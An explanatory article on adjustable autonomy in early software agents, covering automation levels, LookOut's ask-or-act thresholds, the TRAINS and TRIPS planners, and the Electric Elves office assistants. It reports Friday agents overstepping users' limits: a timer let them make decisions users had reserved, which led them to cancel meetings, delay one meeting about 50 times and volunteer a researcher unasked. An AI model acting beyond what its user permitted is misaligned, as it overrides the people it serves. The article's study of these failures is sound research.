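# Adjustable Autonomy and Transfer of Control in Early Agent Systems

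## The problem of deciding who decides

Adjustable autonomy is the ability of a software agent, spacecraft controller or robot to change, while it works, how many decisions it makes itself and how many it leaves to people. Researchers began to treat it as a separate subject in the 1990s.

A software assistant manages one person's calendar. A meeting starts in ten minutes, the other attendees are walking to the room, and the assistant can't reliably tell whether its user will attend. The user knows, but may be driving, in another meeting, or out of phone coverage, and may not read a message for an hour. If the assistant asks and waits for an answer, the other attendees have to wait too, but if it acts on a guess, it may cancel a meeting that its user was about to join.

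In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe call this the most frequent and most difficult decision for the assistants in Electric Elves, a system that ran at their own institute. They note that an assistant can postpone the decision by announcing that the meeting will start fifteen minutes late. The delay doesn't establish whether the user is coming, but it leaves more time for an answer, though it disrupts everyone's schedule. An action like this, which gains time by changing what teammates expect, is a *coordination change*.

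Scerri and colleagues list four rules from earlier work for when an agent should hand a decision to a person. The first is to hand over when the expected utility of doing so (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is higher than that of acting alone. The others are to hand over when the agent's uncertainty is high, when a mistake could do serious harm, or only when the agent lacks the capability to decide. Under the uncertainty rule, the calendar assistant would ask its user. It probably would under the harm rule too, since wrongly cancelling a meeting is disruptive. But the user might still not have answered at two minutes past the hour, with five people waiting in the room. Scerri and colleagues object that their predecessors had one agent and one user in mind, and treated the matter as a single choice between asking and acting. Their account of earlier work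 is not neutral, since they were proposing a rival method, and an expected-utility rule could in principle include the harm caused by delay. Still, a rule that ends with asking the user is incomplete, because users do not always reply.

### Terms

A *transfer of control* passes the right to make one decision from one party to another. Control can pass in either direction, and several times for the same decision. For example, an assistant may ask the user to decide, get no reply, and take the decision back. An assistant that hands over a decision by email may have no way to check whether the user opened the message, so the user can hold a decision without knowing it.

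Engineers who built remote-controlled manipulators in the 1970s made a related distinction between *sharing* and *trading* control. A person and a computer share control when both work on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when one hands the task to the other. A transfer of control is a trade that covers a single decision instead of a whole task.

*Adjustable autonomy* is the wider term, and its definitions differ on who changes the agent's autonomy. For Scerri and colleagues, it means entities varying their own autonomy as the situation changes. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) similarly describes it as the strategies by which an agent chooses whether it, a human user or another agent should make a decision. Other researchers used the term for machines whose autonomy a person adjusts by hand. In the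 broad sense, an agent's share of the decisions can change during the work, at its own initiative or at a person's.

*Mixed initiative* concerns the conversation between a person and a machine more than the question of which one decides. Either can start, steer or interrupt the work on a shared task. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a 1999 set of essays in the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems, defines it as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best at the most suitable moment. Its example is AIDE, a program that helps a user explore a dataset by suggesting what to look at next, though the user can also direct the exploration. Jiang and Arkin (2015) found no consensus on the definition, and noted that the best-known versions came from work on conversational and planning software and suited that setting in particular.

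A system can have adjustable autonomy or mixed initiative without having both. If only the operator can change a robot's level of autonomy, the robot is adjustable, but the operator holds all the initiative. A planning program might trade suggestions freely with its user, yet its autonomy is fixed if the user always makes the final choice.

### May, can, and who starts

Scerri and colleagues defined the problem formally in six parts: an agent, a joint activity, the agent's role in that activity, the constraints between that role and everyone else's, a decision, and the set of parties able to make the decision. In the meeting example, the agent is the calendar assistant and the joint activity is the meeting. The assistant's role is to ensure that its user arrives at the scheduled time, and the constraint is that everyone arrives together. The decision is whether the user will attend, and either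 the user or the assistant can make it. The agent must then choose the transfers of control and coordination changes that give the team the highest expected utility, which may differ from what suits its own user.

The last of the six parts covers only the ability to decide, which is separate from permission. Permission comes from a person, an employer or a written rule, and it need not follow competence. For example, a user can forbid the assistant ever to cancel a meeting with her director, however good its guesses become. Once people were using the assistants in their daily lives, Scerri and colleagues found that users sometimes wanted this kind of control, and added constraints that let a user prohibit or require particular actions.

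The ability to make a decision depends on information, skill, time and being reachable, and it can change within minutes. A user in a railway tunnel has the most information but cannot be reached to make the decision. The assistant starts with almost no information, but it can decide reasonably well once a position report shows that its user is forty miles away.

The remaining question is *who starts the change*. The assistant can pass the decision to the user because its own estimate is poor, or the user can step in unasked. With an experimental manipulator at MIT in the late 1970s, the operator could interrupt a stored program and take over at once by pulling on the control stick. Although the operator had the permission, ability and initiative to take over, the control arm and the working arm were usually in different positions at that moment. The designers had to add a transition state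 that brought the two back into line before work went on.

The questions of who starts a change, who is able to decide on it and who has the right to decide are easy to confuse because one event often answers all three. When a user clicks "cancel the meeting", she starts the change, shows that she can decide and exercises her right to do so. The distinction becomes clear when something goes wrong. If an assistant reads the situation correctly but cancels a meeting of a kind it was told to leave alone, it was able to decide but didn't have permission.

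### Ten levels

The best-known way of describing a division of work between person and machine is older than the field. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their 188-page report contains a ten-step scale that runs from the person doing the whole job of deciding to the computer doing it. Each step is a *level of automation*. Six of the ten, with the calendar assistant as the example:

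| Level | Division of work | The meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the computer an instruction to carry out | The user decides to cancel and has the assistant send the notice |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The assistant lists "attend", "delay" and "cancel", and recommends "delay" |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The assistant prepares the delay and sends it after a "yes" |
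| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person in good time to stop it | The assistant will send the delay in five minutes unless the user objects |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The assistant delays the meeting, then tells the user |
| 10 | The computer does the job if it judges that the job needs doing, and reports if it judges that the person should hear of it | The assistant delays the meeting or leaves it alone, and the user may never find out |

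If the user doesn't answer a message, a level 5 assistant leaves the meeting as it was, while a level 6 assistant goes ahead with the delay. For an assistant whose user is often out of reach, this difference largely determines what happens when something goes wrong. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without waiting for a reply, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns afterwards.

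In these terms, adjusting an agent's autonomy means moving it along the scale while it works. An assistant might operate at level 7 for a routine team lunch and drop to level 5 for a meeting with the director. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still cites the scale as the canonical example of ranking systems by how much authority they hold. Objections to thinking in levels at all came later and form a separate literature.

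### Four stages

Sheridan returned to the subject with two psychologists in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far, partly because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can choose a level of automation for each stage, from low to high.

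A hypothetical version of the calendar assistant reads its user's position from a satellite receiver every few minutes without prompting, so it is highly automated at gathering information. It is also highly automated at analysis, since it works out an arrival time from the distance and the traffic. It is near the bottom of the scale for choosing, because it then shows the user three buttons and does nothing until the user presses one. After the press, it notifies all the attendees and books a new room by itself, which puts it near the top of the scale for acting.

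It is just as easy to build the reverse arrangement, a program that gathers almost no information by itself but chooses and acts entirely alone. A cruder program of this kind cannot detect where its user is and relies on the user to type "confirmed". Ten minutes before a meeting starts, it cancels the meeting if the user has not confirmed.

Mirsky and colleagues use much the same division for assistants built on language models. A user may let such an assistant collect information but still expect to make the consequential decisions. The user may accept it moving a routine appointment, for example, but not cancelling an important meeting. Asking for approval every time makes the assistant useless, while acting too freely violates the user's expectations. They describe the choice between acting, asking, waiting and handing over control as an established problem in adjustable autonomy, and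 they include cases where the user is slow to reply or the action is already under way.

### Markov decision processes

An agent that has to choose between asking, waiting and deciding needs some way to compare them. Much of the technical work used a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of states, actions, chances and rewards from which one can compute the best action in each state. In a two-state version of the meeting, with illustrative numbers, the question is either open or settled. While it is open, the assistant can decide alone, which settles the question and is worth 4 points on average after allowing for wrong guesses. Or it can wait five minutes for the user, which loses the team 1 point. If the user answers, the question is settled and the team gains 10 points; if not, the assistant faces the same choice again. If the chance of an answer is one half each time, the value V of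 waiting satisfies V = −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V, so V is 8 and waiting is better. If the chance is one in ten, V falls to 0 and the assistant should decide alone. The two options are equally good when the chance is one in six. The resulting table of the best action for each state is the *MDP policy*.

In an office, the fifth minute of waiting disrupts people more than the first. A designer can represent this by adding states, such as one for each minute before and after the scheduled start. Scerri and colleagues chose MDPs because they represent harms, benefits and uncertainty explicitly, and solving them involves looking ahead through whole sequences of actions. An agent can then find, for example, that one long delay disturbs people less than several short ones.

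### Why the 1990s

The same problem arose in three kinds of machine within a few years. It was most obvious in spacecraft. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars and hours to reach the outer planets, so nobody on Earth can approve each step as it happens. Autonomy was also a way to save money. NASA wanted to cut the cost of a mission from billions of dollars to under $100 million, and it was reducing the staff who ran its space systems from the ground. Yet engineers still had to be able to step in when something broke.

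In office software, the problem arose as a question of trust. Programs could now filter mail or arrange meetings on a person's behalf, but many people declined to let them because they doubted the programs' competence and disliked the feeling of losing control over what was sent in their name. Most agent frameworks of the time either gave the user no role or required the user at every step.

Robots were the third case, often with one operator who also had other work to do. Engineers at Johnson Space Center in Houston had been installing the same control software in a series of machines since 1994. They repeatedly needed to change how much the software did by itself, and in late 1995 they made this need the subject of a research programme.

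These groups met in 1999, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a spring symposium called "Agents with Adjustable Autonomy". The papers ranged from control systems for crewed spaceflight to a theory of delegation in which an agent that accepts a task may itself narrow or widen what its client handed over. A robotic wheelchair was one of the plainest cases. In a crowd, its automatic navigation would stop the chair or turn it away from where the occupant wanted to go, and the occupant usually responded with a manual override that also switched off the safety features. The researchers explored two alternatives, one of which was a dial that let the occupant choose a setting between automatic navigation and manual override.

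## Planning together and asking first: TRAINS, TRIPS and LookOut

During the 1990s a group at the University of Rochester built programs that plan transport by talking with a person. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996), in *TRAINS-95*, argue that neither a logistics manager nor a computer can do this kind of planning well alone. The plans contain more detail than a person can keep track of. But a program can't take over, because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter, and managers make many of their choices by intuition. So the group had the manager and the program build the plan together in conversation.

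TRAINS-95 shows its user a map of cities in eastern North America and the railway lines between them. The user has to get trains to certain cities, and can speak, type or click on the map. The user and the program are roughly equal partners in the dialogue. The user provides the goals and preferences, and the program manages the details of the routes.

TRAINS-95 has a deliberately weak route planner, although a perfect one would have been easy to write for so small a map. The planner can only connect cities less than four hops apart, and it picks at random among the possible paths. Bad weather and track repairs also turn up during a session. All of this forces the user to step in, which is useful for studying conversation. But TRAINS-95 can't show that people and programs plan better together than apart, because its designers built in the program's need for help.

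### One exchange, step by step

Ferguson and colleagues print a real session of fifteen turns. The user first names Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal as destinations, and the program highlights them on the map. The user then asks to send the trains from Chicago to Detroit. The program immediately draws a route through Toledo and says that bad weather there will add five hours to the trip. The user replies that the delay is fine and moves on to the next trip, from Atlanta to Syracuse.

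This time the program can't produce a route, so it asks the user, who suggests going through Charleston and Pittsburgh. The program draws a line that also passes through Cincinnati and warns of construction delays there. The user changes the route to Charleston and Buffalo, and the program redraws it without further warnings.

In such a session, the program cycles through four steps. It identifies the goal under discussion, gathers constraints on the solution, and produces a solution as soon as it can, which either side may then criticise. After criticism, the program returns to gathering constraints, and once the solution is accepted, it moves on to a new goal. The program can criticise its own proposal, as it did with Toledo. It had no information about whether the user would mind a five-hour delay, so it reported the delay and left the judgement to the user.

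Since the user could reject any route, TRAINS-95 had a great deal of mixed initiative but hardly any adjustable autonomy.

Ferguson and colleagues based the design on their analysis of an hour of conversation between pairs of people solving similar problems. Only 23 percent of what people said proposed an action, and another 25 percent evaluated or compared options. The rest covered matters such as establishing the facts, checking that they had understood each other and discussing how to tackle the problem. A conventional planner, which takes a complete goal and returns a complete plan, could not have contributed to most of that conversation.

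### When the program mishears "no"

When the program was unsure what the user meant, Allen, Miller and colleagues had it choose one interpretation and risk a mistake instead of stopping to ask (*Robust Understanding in a Dialogue System*, 1996). They reasoned that correcting a poor plan takes a user less effort than explaining a perfect one over and over, particularly when the speech recogniser gets about 30 percent of the words wrong.

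They tested the system on sixteen undergraduates from computer science courses, none of whom had used it before. After a tutorial of under two and a half minutes and a little practice, each student attempted five routing tasks, some by voice and some by keyboard. The students met the stated goals in 73 of the 80 attempts. Tasks done by voice took 68 percent as long as those done by keyboard, and the routes were about equally good. The experiment didn't compare students using the system with people planning alone, so the results measure how usable the conversation was but not how much the system helped.

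In one session outside the experiment, a user rejected a route with "no" and asked to go from Detroit to Washington via Cincinnati. The speech recogniser turned "no" into "now" and dropped Cincinnati, so the sentence looked like an approval followed by a new instruction. But under the existing plan the train had already left Detroit and no other train was there, so the program treated the sentence as a correction. It guessed that the user wanted to avoid the delays it had just mentioned and drew a new route. The user accepted it and forgot about Cincinnati.

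The students failed in seven attempts, all of them by voice. In four, the program mistook a rejection for an acceptance. When the student kept trying to fix the route, the program added each correction to the end of it, so the train overshot its destination. In the other three, the student misread what the program had done and stopped, believing the task was complete.

Proposing first and correcting afterwards is a good policy only if the program carries out the corrections. The next version used realistic distances and travel times, which gave users more to correct. Stent and Allen (1997), in *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, again tested sixteen people and counted 64 dialogues, leaving out each person's first as practice. Users failed to meet the goals in 17 dialogues. In seven of those, the user had solved the task but then undid the solution while trying to improve a route. One person finished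 in two minutes and spent another seven trying to change a single route. Users would phrase a change five or six ways, and the program would carry out none of them. Stent and Allen attributed most of the trouble to the dialogue and planning components, and traced some of the trouble to a bug that they later fixed. They had set out to compare versions of the language software, but the differences were not statistically significant.

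One participant suggested that the program ask whether to lock a finished route and, if the user agreed, not change it until the user explicitly unlocked it. This would limit what the program was allowed to do, however well it planned.

Users also didn't take all the initiative they could have. In a sixth task, which Stent and Allen kept out of the main results, users had to get as many trains as possible to Scranton, with no route longer than 25 hours and no stretch of track used twice. Very few asked the program how long their routes would take. Only two users met all the conditions, and Stent and Allen attribute their success to luck because neither had asked about route times.

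### TRIPS and the evacuation of Pacifica

The group's next system dealt with a harder problem. In *TRIPS*, Ferguson and Allen (1999) describe a planning assistant whose user has to evacuate the imaginary island of Pacifica before a hurricane arrives, using vehicles with different capabilities. Experimenters could make the task harder by adding people, changing the vehicles or altering the roads. Ferguson and Allen (2000) note in *The Pacifica Domain* that TRIPS could not solve the harder versions on its own. The researchers therefore no longer had to weaken the route planner deliberately to make a person necessary.

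A transcript from the University of Rochester records a session with the 1997 version. The user orders a truck to bring people from the town of Calypso to the town of Delta and asks how long it will take. The program gives 6 hours and 54 minutes. The user asks about the coast road instead, learns it would take 8 hours and 52 minutes, and drops the idea. Later the user reports that the bridge at Delta is out. The program highlights the actions in the plan that may need revising but doesn't revise them. The user sends one truck along the coast after all, has the other stop at South Delta, and uses a helicopter for the remaining leg. The user then runs a simulation, and the plan succeeds in 94 percent of 250 runs.

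Most of that session consists of changing a plan, and Ferguson and Allen found that in TRIPS, revising plans mattered more than making them from scratch. Users can't state all their goals at the start, and they discover new constraints as they go.

The design of TRIPS also let it take the initiative in the middle of a conversation, which a strict exchange of commands and answers doesn't allow. According to the University of Rochester's *TRIPS Architecture*, separate components interpreted the user's input, decided what to do and produced the replies, and all three ran at the same time. The component that decided what to do could set a request aside to work on something more urgent.

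### LookOut

TRAINS-95 was designed with a fixed preference for guessing over asking. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) instead based the choice on a calculation, which his program LookOut repeated for every email.

LookOut ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If the probability was moderate, it asked first, through a dialog box or an animated character that could speak and listen for a reply. If the probability was low, it did nothing, though the user could still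 start it by clicking an icon.

Horvitz derives the design from twelve principles. Automation should offer real value over doing the job by hand. The program should consider its uncertainty about what the user wants, the user's attention, and the costs and benefits of acting. It should ask about important uncertainties when the answer is worth bothering the user for.

Several principles concern what happens after a wrong guess. The user should be able to start or stop the service easily and refine its results, and mistakes should do little harm. A program that is unsure should do less, but do it correctly. For example, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week. The remaining principles are to behave politely, to remember recent interactions so that the user can refer back to them, and to keep learning from the user.

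Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. The delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut used this pattern to decide when to offer help. He reports no figures on how often people welcomed the offers, so the case for LookOut rests mainly on the reasoning behind it. That reasoning has lasted, and Mutlu's slides for a university course on interaction design present the paper as the foundational framework for programs that act unprompted.

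### Deriving the thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the appointment. Each of the three options has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if not, and LookOut takes the option with the highest expected utility. With illustrative values:

| Option | User wants it | User doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −0.5 | *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.5 |
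| Ask | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.3*p* + 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |

Horvitz uses a utility scale from 0 to 1, so the −0.5 would not appear in his version. Adding 0.5 to every value and dividing the result by 1.5 converts the table to his scale without changing the choices.

Each expected utility is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the best option changes where two lines cross. Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 0.3*p* + 0.5 = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 0.5/1.3, or about 0.385. Acting and asking are equally good when 1.5*p* − 0.5 = 0.3*p* + 0.5, which gives *p* = 1/1.2, or about 0.833. The program therefore does nothing below 0.385, asks between 0.385 and 0.833, and acts above that. If it had no way to ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.6.

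The asking band is wide because asking first is only 0.2 worse than making the appointment when the user wants it, and a full point better when the user doesn't.

Suppose now that interruptions become more costly, perhaps because the user is writing against a deadline. Subtracting the same extra cost from both values for asking moves the two thresholds towards each other:

| Extra cost of asking | Does nothing below | Acts above | Width of asking band |
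|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.385 | 0.833 | 0.449 |
| 0.1 | 0.462 | 0.750 | 0.288 |
| 0.2 | 0.538 | 0.667 | 0.128 |
| 0.28 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

If the extra penalty for asking reaches 0.28, the band closes, and above that the program never asks. Awkwardly, this means the program may act without asking because the user is too busy for a question. For an email with *p* = 0.7, asking is originally worth 0.71 and acting 0.55, so the program asks. An extra penalty of 0.2 lowers the value of asking to 0.51, so the program makes the appointment without asking.

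Horvitz's account contains a partial remedy, since he notes that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If that harm rises by 0.2 as well, the value of acting falls to 0.49 and the program asks after all, though only just. A designer who adjusts the estimate of one harm without the other can therefore get the wrong behaviour. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

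### What the rule leaves out

LookOut calculated the value of asking on the assumption that the user would answer. If the user stayed silent, its animated character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the user seemed likely to want the service, or when the user made a thinking noise such as "hmm". LookOut did not account for this procedure when it compared utilities.

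A designer could include the chance of an answer in the calculation. Suppose that users answer only half the time, and that an unanswered question is worth 0 if they wanted the appointment and still 0.5 if they didn't. The value of asking when the user wants the appointment then drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and the asking band shrinks to between 0.556 and 0.625. The program would ask less often, but the calculation would still not determine how long to wait for a reply or what to do if none came.

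Those are choices about a sequence of actions, but the rule covers only one choice at a time. LookOut re-estimated the probability as the user opened other messages, and Horvitz suggests letting the utilities vary with time, but neither produces a plan such as asking, waiting five minutes and then deciding alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe later computed strategies of that kind for the Electric Elves assistants.

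LookOut did little harm by giving up when the user didn't answer its question, because the message stayed in the inbox, the icon stayed on the screen, and the user could still make the appointment an hour later. The utilities also measured value only to the user. If a colleague emailed to ask whether to book a table for lunch, the calculation did not include the inconvenience to her of waiting for a reply.

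## The Electric Elves office assistants

Electric Elves was a team of software assistants that a research group used in its daily work at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California. It ran around the clock from June 2000, and the published results cover the seven months to December. Unlike LookOut, which served one person at one computer, the Elves acted for people who had meetings with one another, so a poor decision by one person's assistant also wasted other people's time.

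According to the Information Sciences Institute's *Electric Elves* website, the project combined several of the institute's existing agent projects. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for it. The paper *Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes a system of about fifteen agents, nine of which represented one person each. The others included a flight tracker, a scheduler and two matchmakers, one for finding people who could do a task and one for finding people with shared research interests.

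### What Friday did

The researchers called each personal agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. To estimate whether its user would get to a meeting on time, Friday used the user's calendar, infrared signals inside the building, activity on the user's computer and, outdoors, a satellite receiver attached to a Palm VII handheld. If the user seemed too far away to arrive in time, Friday sent a message to the user's phone, handheld or workstation asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without the user. Friday then passed the answer to the other attendees' Fridays, which notified their users.

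Fridays also posted their users' locations on a web page so colleagues could find them. The agents ordered lunch by picking meals that other people had rated highly and faxing the order to a nearby restaurant. The owner of a local Subway said the business might have to think about marketing to computers. When a visitor was flying in on the day of a meeting, the agents tracked the flight and delayed the meeting if the plane was late.

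The agents chose a presenter for the group's research meetings by auction. Each bid recorded both whether the person was capable of giving the presentation and whether they were willing. Bids could arrive over several days, and some people never bid. The agent running the auction therefore had to decide whether to close it or wait for a better bid, although waiting would leave the presenter less time to prepare. The agent could also let the human team leader choose. Scerri and colleagues considered this option useful because agents that each behaved responsibly might still pick the same person week after week.

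### Two decision trees and a timer

The first version of Friday borrowed its method from CAP, an earlier program that learned how its user liked to schedule meetings. The method used C4.5, an algorithm that turns examples into a decision tree, which is a series of questions that leads to a conclusion. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked the user what to do. It used the answers to learn a tree that predicted the user's preferred action. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future, and it used those answers to learn a second tree that predicted when to ask.

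Suppose a user is still at home at nine on several Mondays and each time tells Friday to cancel her first meeting. She adds that it needn't ask again. On the next such Monday, the tree for asking outputs "act alone", the tree for actions outputs "cancel", and Friday cancels the meeting.

Initial tests were promising, but when Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it asked and then waited indefinitely for a reply. Chalupsky and colleagues explain that users would refuse to let Friday make certain decisions and would then sometimes be unavailable to make them. Meanwhile, the other attendees waited in the meeting room and received no word.

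The researchers added a timer to the decisions that users had said they wanted to keep. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday took the action the first tree recommended. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moved Friday from level 5 (acting only with approval) to nearly level 6 (acting unless stopped).

How often the timer overrode a user depended on how quickly people answered. Suppose, for illustration, that replies take ten minutes on average and that the chance of a reply within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). About 39 percent of replies would then arrive within five minutes. Friday would make the decision itself in the other 61 percent of cases, even though its user had told it not to.

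The training examples had a related weakness. Friday collected them by asking users, so they came from occasions when a user was there to answer, but the timer made Friday rely on them when nobody was answering. A user stuck in traffic may want something different from what she wanted at her desk, and Friday had few ways to learn that.

### Four failures

The group ran this version day and night, and Scerri and colleagues describe four of the failures that followed. In one, the Friday belonging to Milind Tambe, who led part of the project, cancelled a meeting with the division director. They attribute this to overgeneralisation, meaning that the tree had learned too broad a rule from its training examples. They also conclude that Friday needed to consider the potential harm of a risky decision. The tree predicted what the user would choose without estimating how bad a wrong prediction would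 be.

That matters even for an accurate tree. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the tree is right nine times out of ten when it recommends cancelling. A correct cancellation gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 50, because the meeting is with the director. Cancelling then averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50, or −3.2 points, so Friday should ask even if the interruption loses 3 points. For a routine lunch, where a wrong cancellation loses only 5 points, Friday could cancel on an equally accurate recommendation without asking.

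David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting after he had not replied for five minutes. The fault was in the timer, which forced Friday to choose when it still had little evidence of what Pynadath wanted. Postponing the meeting would have done less damage and given him longer to reply, but the timer worked the same way whether or not the group could easily correct the action.

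Another Friday agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was correctly applying a learned rule, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. Friday also didn't plan ahead, so it never compared a series of short delays with one long one.

Adding penalties to the rule would not have been enough to prevent this. Suppose that starting without the user loses the team 3 points and a five-minute delay loses it 1. An agent that compares only the two losses will delay the meeting, and five minutes later it will make the same comparison and delay again. After 50 delays, the team has lost 50 points to avoid losing 3. LookOut's calculation could lead to the same error. To avoid it, an agent has to look ahead or at least count the delays it has already made.

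In the last of the four cases, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, because the tree had overgeneralised from a few examples. Chalupsky and colleagues, who describe what is evidently the same incident without naming him, add that Friday tried asking the user first. It had therefore correctly recognised that the decision was the user's, but when the timer ran out, it followed the bad rule. Making no bid would have been safe, because the auctions didn't need a bid from everyone. A later auction found a willing presenter from only four bids.

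Scerri and colleagues accept that the trees might eventually have learned to handle all of this, but only with a very large amount of training data. An office is a poor place to collect that data, because meetings with the division director are presumably rare and any mistakes Friday learned from would involve real meetings.

The researchers replaced the decision trees with Markov decision processes, which could plan several steps ahead. For some meetings, the new Friday asked its user what to do five minutes before the start. If the user hadn't answered by the start time, Friday kept waiting. If the user still hadn't arrived five minutes after the start time, Friday delayed the meeting by fifteen minutes on its own.

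### Seven months of use

Ten people used the Elves heavily during the seven months, though usually only five to ten personal agents were running at once. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings in that time and others had more than 250. Two published accounts give figures for how often the agents acted alone, and the figures differ:

| | Scerri and colleagues | Chalupsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
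| Meetings monitored | Nearly 700 | 1,128 |
| Meetings delayed or rescheduled | About half, for most users | 285 (25 percent) |
| Share of those that agents moved alone | Usually half or more | 230 of 285 (81 percent) |
| Auctions that agents settled | 5 of 7 | 6 of 8 |

Part of the gap may come from what each group counted. Scerri and colleagues include regular meetings cancelled because someone was travelling, and they describe the typical user, while Chalupsky and colleagues give totals for the whole system. Neither difference explains why one account includes over 400 more meetings than the other. In both accounts, agents moved roughly a fifth to a quarter of all meetings without a person deciding, and people still often stepped in.

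A high share of autonomous delays doesn't show that the delays were right, because needless postponements would raise the figure too. The better evidence is indirect: group members almost stopped emailing one another to say they were running late, and both accounts report less time waiting in meeting rooms, although neither gives a figure for the time saved.

The auctions were few enough to follow individually. People made the choice twice, in July and September, both times because of unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor. On July 27 the agents gave the slot to someone whose bid marked him as willing but not capable. Scerri and colleagues present this as flexibility, since the team settled on a presenter without an ideal bid, but they don't report how the presentation went. (They date the auctions to 2001 in one table and to 2000 in another. The dates of the deployment point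 to 2000.)

For Scerri and colleagues, the strongest evidence for the redesign is that the agents never repeated any of the four failures. There was good reason to expect an improvement, because a wrongful cancellation now carried a heavy penalty in the agent's calculations and the researchers had effectively prohibited a fourth delay of the same meeting, which made a run of 50 impossible. But adding that simple limit to the old decision trees would also have stopped the 50 delays, so the record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from planning ahead and how much from the limit.

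It is also a before-and-after account by the people who built both versions. Tambe and Pynadath, whose meetings the first version had cancelled, helped write it. No group of users kept the old version for comparison, and Scerri and colleagues don't say how many meetings the old version handled before they replaced it, so its failure rate is unknown. They say that several people began to use the Elves daily only after the redesign, so the two versions had different users and probably different workloads.

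Nearly 700 meetings without a disaster is a good record, but it does not rule out rare disasters. As a rough illustration, if meetings were independent and 1 in 230 ended badly, the chance of 700 without a disaster would be about 5 percent, so a failure rate slightly below 1 in 230 would not be surprising. For a user with 250 meetings in seven months, that would mean about one disaster, such as a cancelled appointment with the director. The mistakes that Scerri and colleagues observed were much milder, typically Friday handing a decision to its user a few minutes earlier than necessary. They note that users' feedback was too subjective to establish whether the agents' choices were the best available.

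### Privacy and punctuality

Users felt they had less privacy because their agents monitored their locations and continually posted them on the web. They also worried about the security of private information, such as the credit card numbers the agents used to order lunch.

Friday needed its user's location to judge whether the user would make it to a meeting. With less information, it would have had to ask or guess more often. Publishing the location on a web page wasn't necessary for that judgement, but it saved colleagues the trouble of tracking the user down. A user might well have accepted the monitoring while objecting to the web page.

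Some users also changed their own behaviour to suit their agents. They preferred to arrive a minute or two early, in case Friday decided that they were late and delayed the meeting. In many offices, nobody would mind a minute's lateness, but an agent could respond to it by formally postponing the meeting and notifying everyone. Arriving early may also have made the agents look better, since it left them with fewer difficult decisions. Scerri and colleagues nonetheless report that most users felt comfortable with their agents and often made use of them.

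Eight years after the deployment, several members of the project returned to these problems in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008). They still call the deployment a success, but they draw lessons from it about privacy, adjustable autonomy and the social norms of an office. They write that they had designed the project to study how software agents coordinate as a team and had not anticipated these other issues. That may be why the first Friday used a method from a program built to advise a single user. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures and harms involving AI, now lists the case as "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

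### The Travel Elves

The researchers also wanted to deploy the Elves at DARPA, their funder. The office version depended on detailed calendar information, and installing it at DARPA raised problems with privacy and access to internal services. So they deployed a different application, the Travel Elves, which could run entirely outside the organisation and reach users through wireless devices such as cell phones.

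The Travel Elves monitored a trip after the traveller had planned it. Knoblock's *Building Software Agents for Planning, Monitoring, and Optimizing Travel* lists separate agents for airfare changes, schedule changes, flight delays, earlier flights, connections and nearby restaurants. The traveller chose which parts of the trip to monitor, and most of the agents only sent messages. In one real case, the agent for earlier flights reported that the traveller's plane from Los Angeles was running 45 minutes late and identified another flight that would arrive hours sooner. The traveller still decided whether to change flights.

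If a flight was going to arrive after 5 p.m., the agent that tracked delays also faxed the hotel in the traveller's name, asking staff to hold the room. One fax, sent to the registration desk for Pynadath, gave his landing time as 7:59 p.m. This was a kind of coordination change, with the hotel in the place of teammates. It was much safer for an agent to do alone than cancelling a meeting, because the hotel would lose nothing by holding the room if the traveller arrived early after all.

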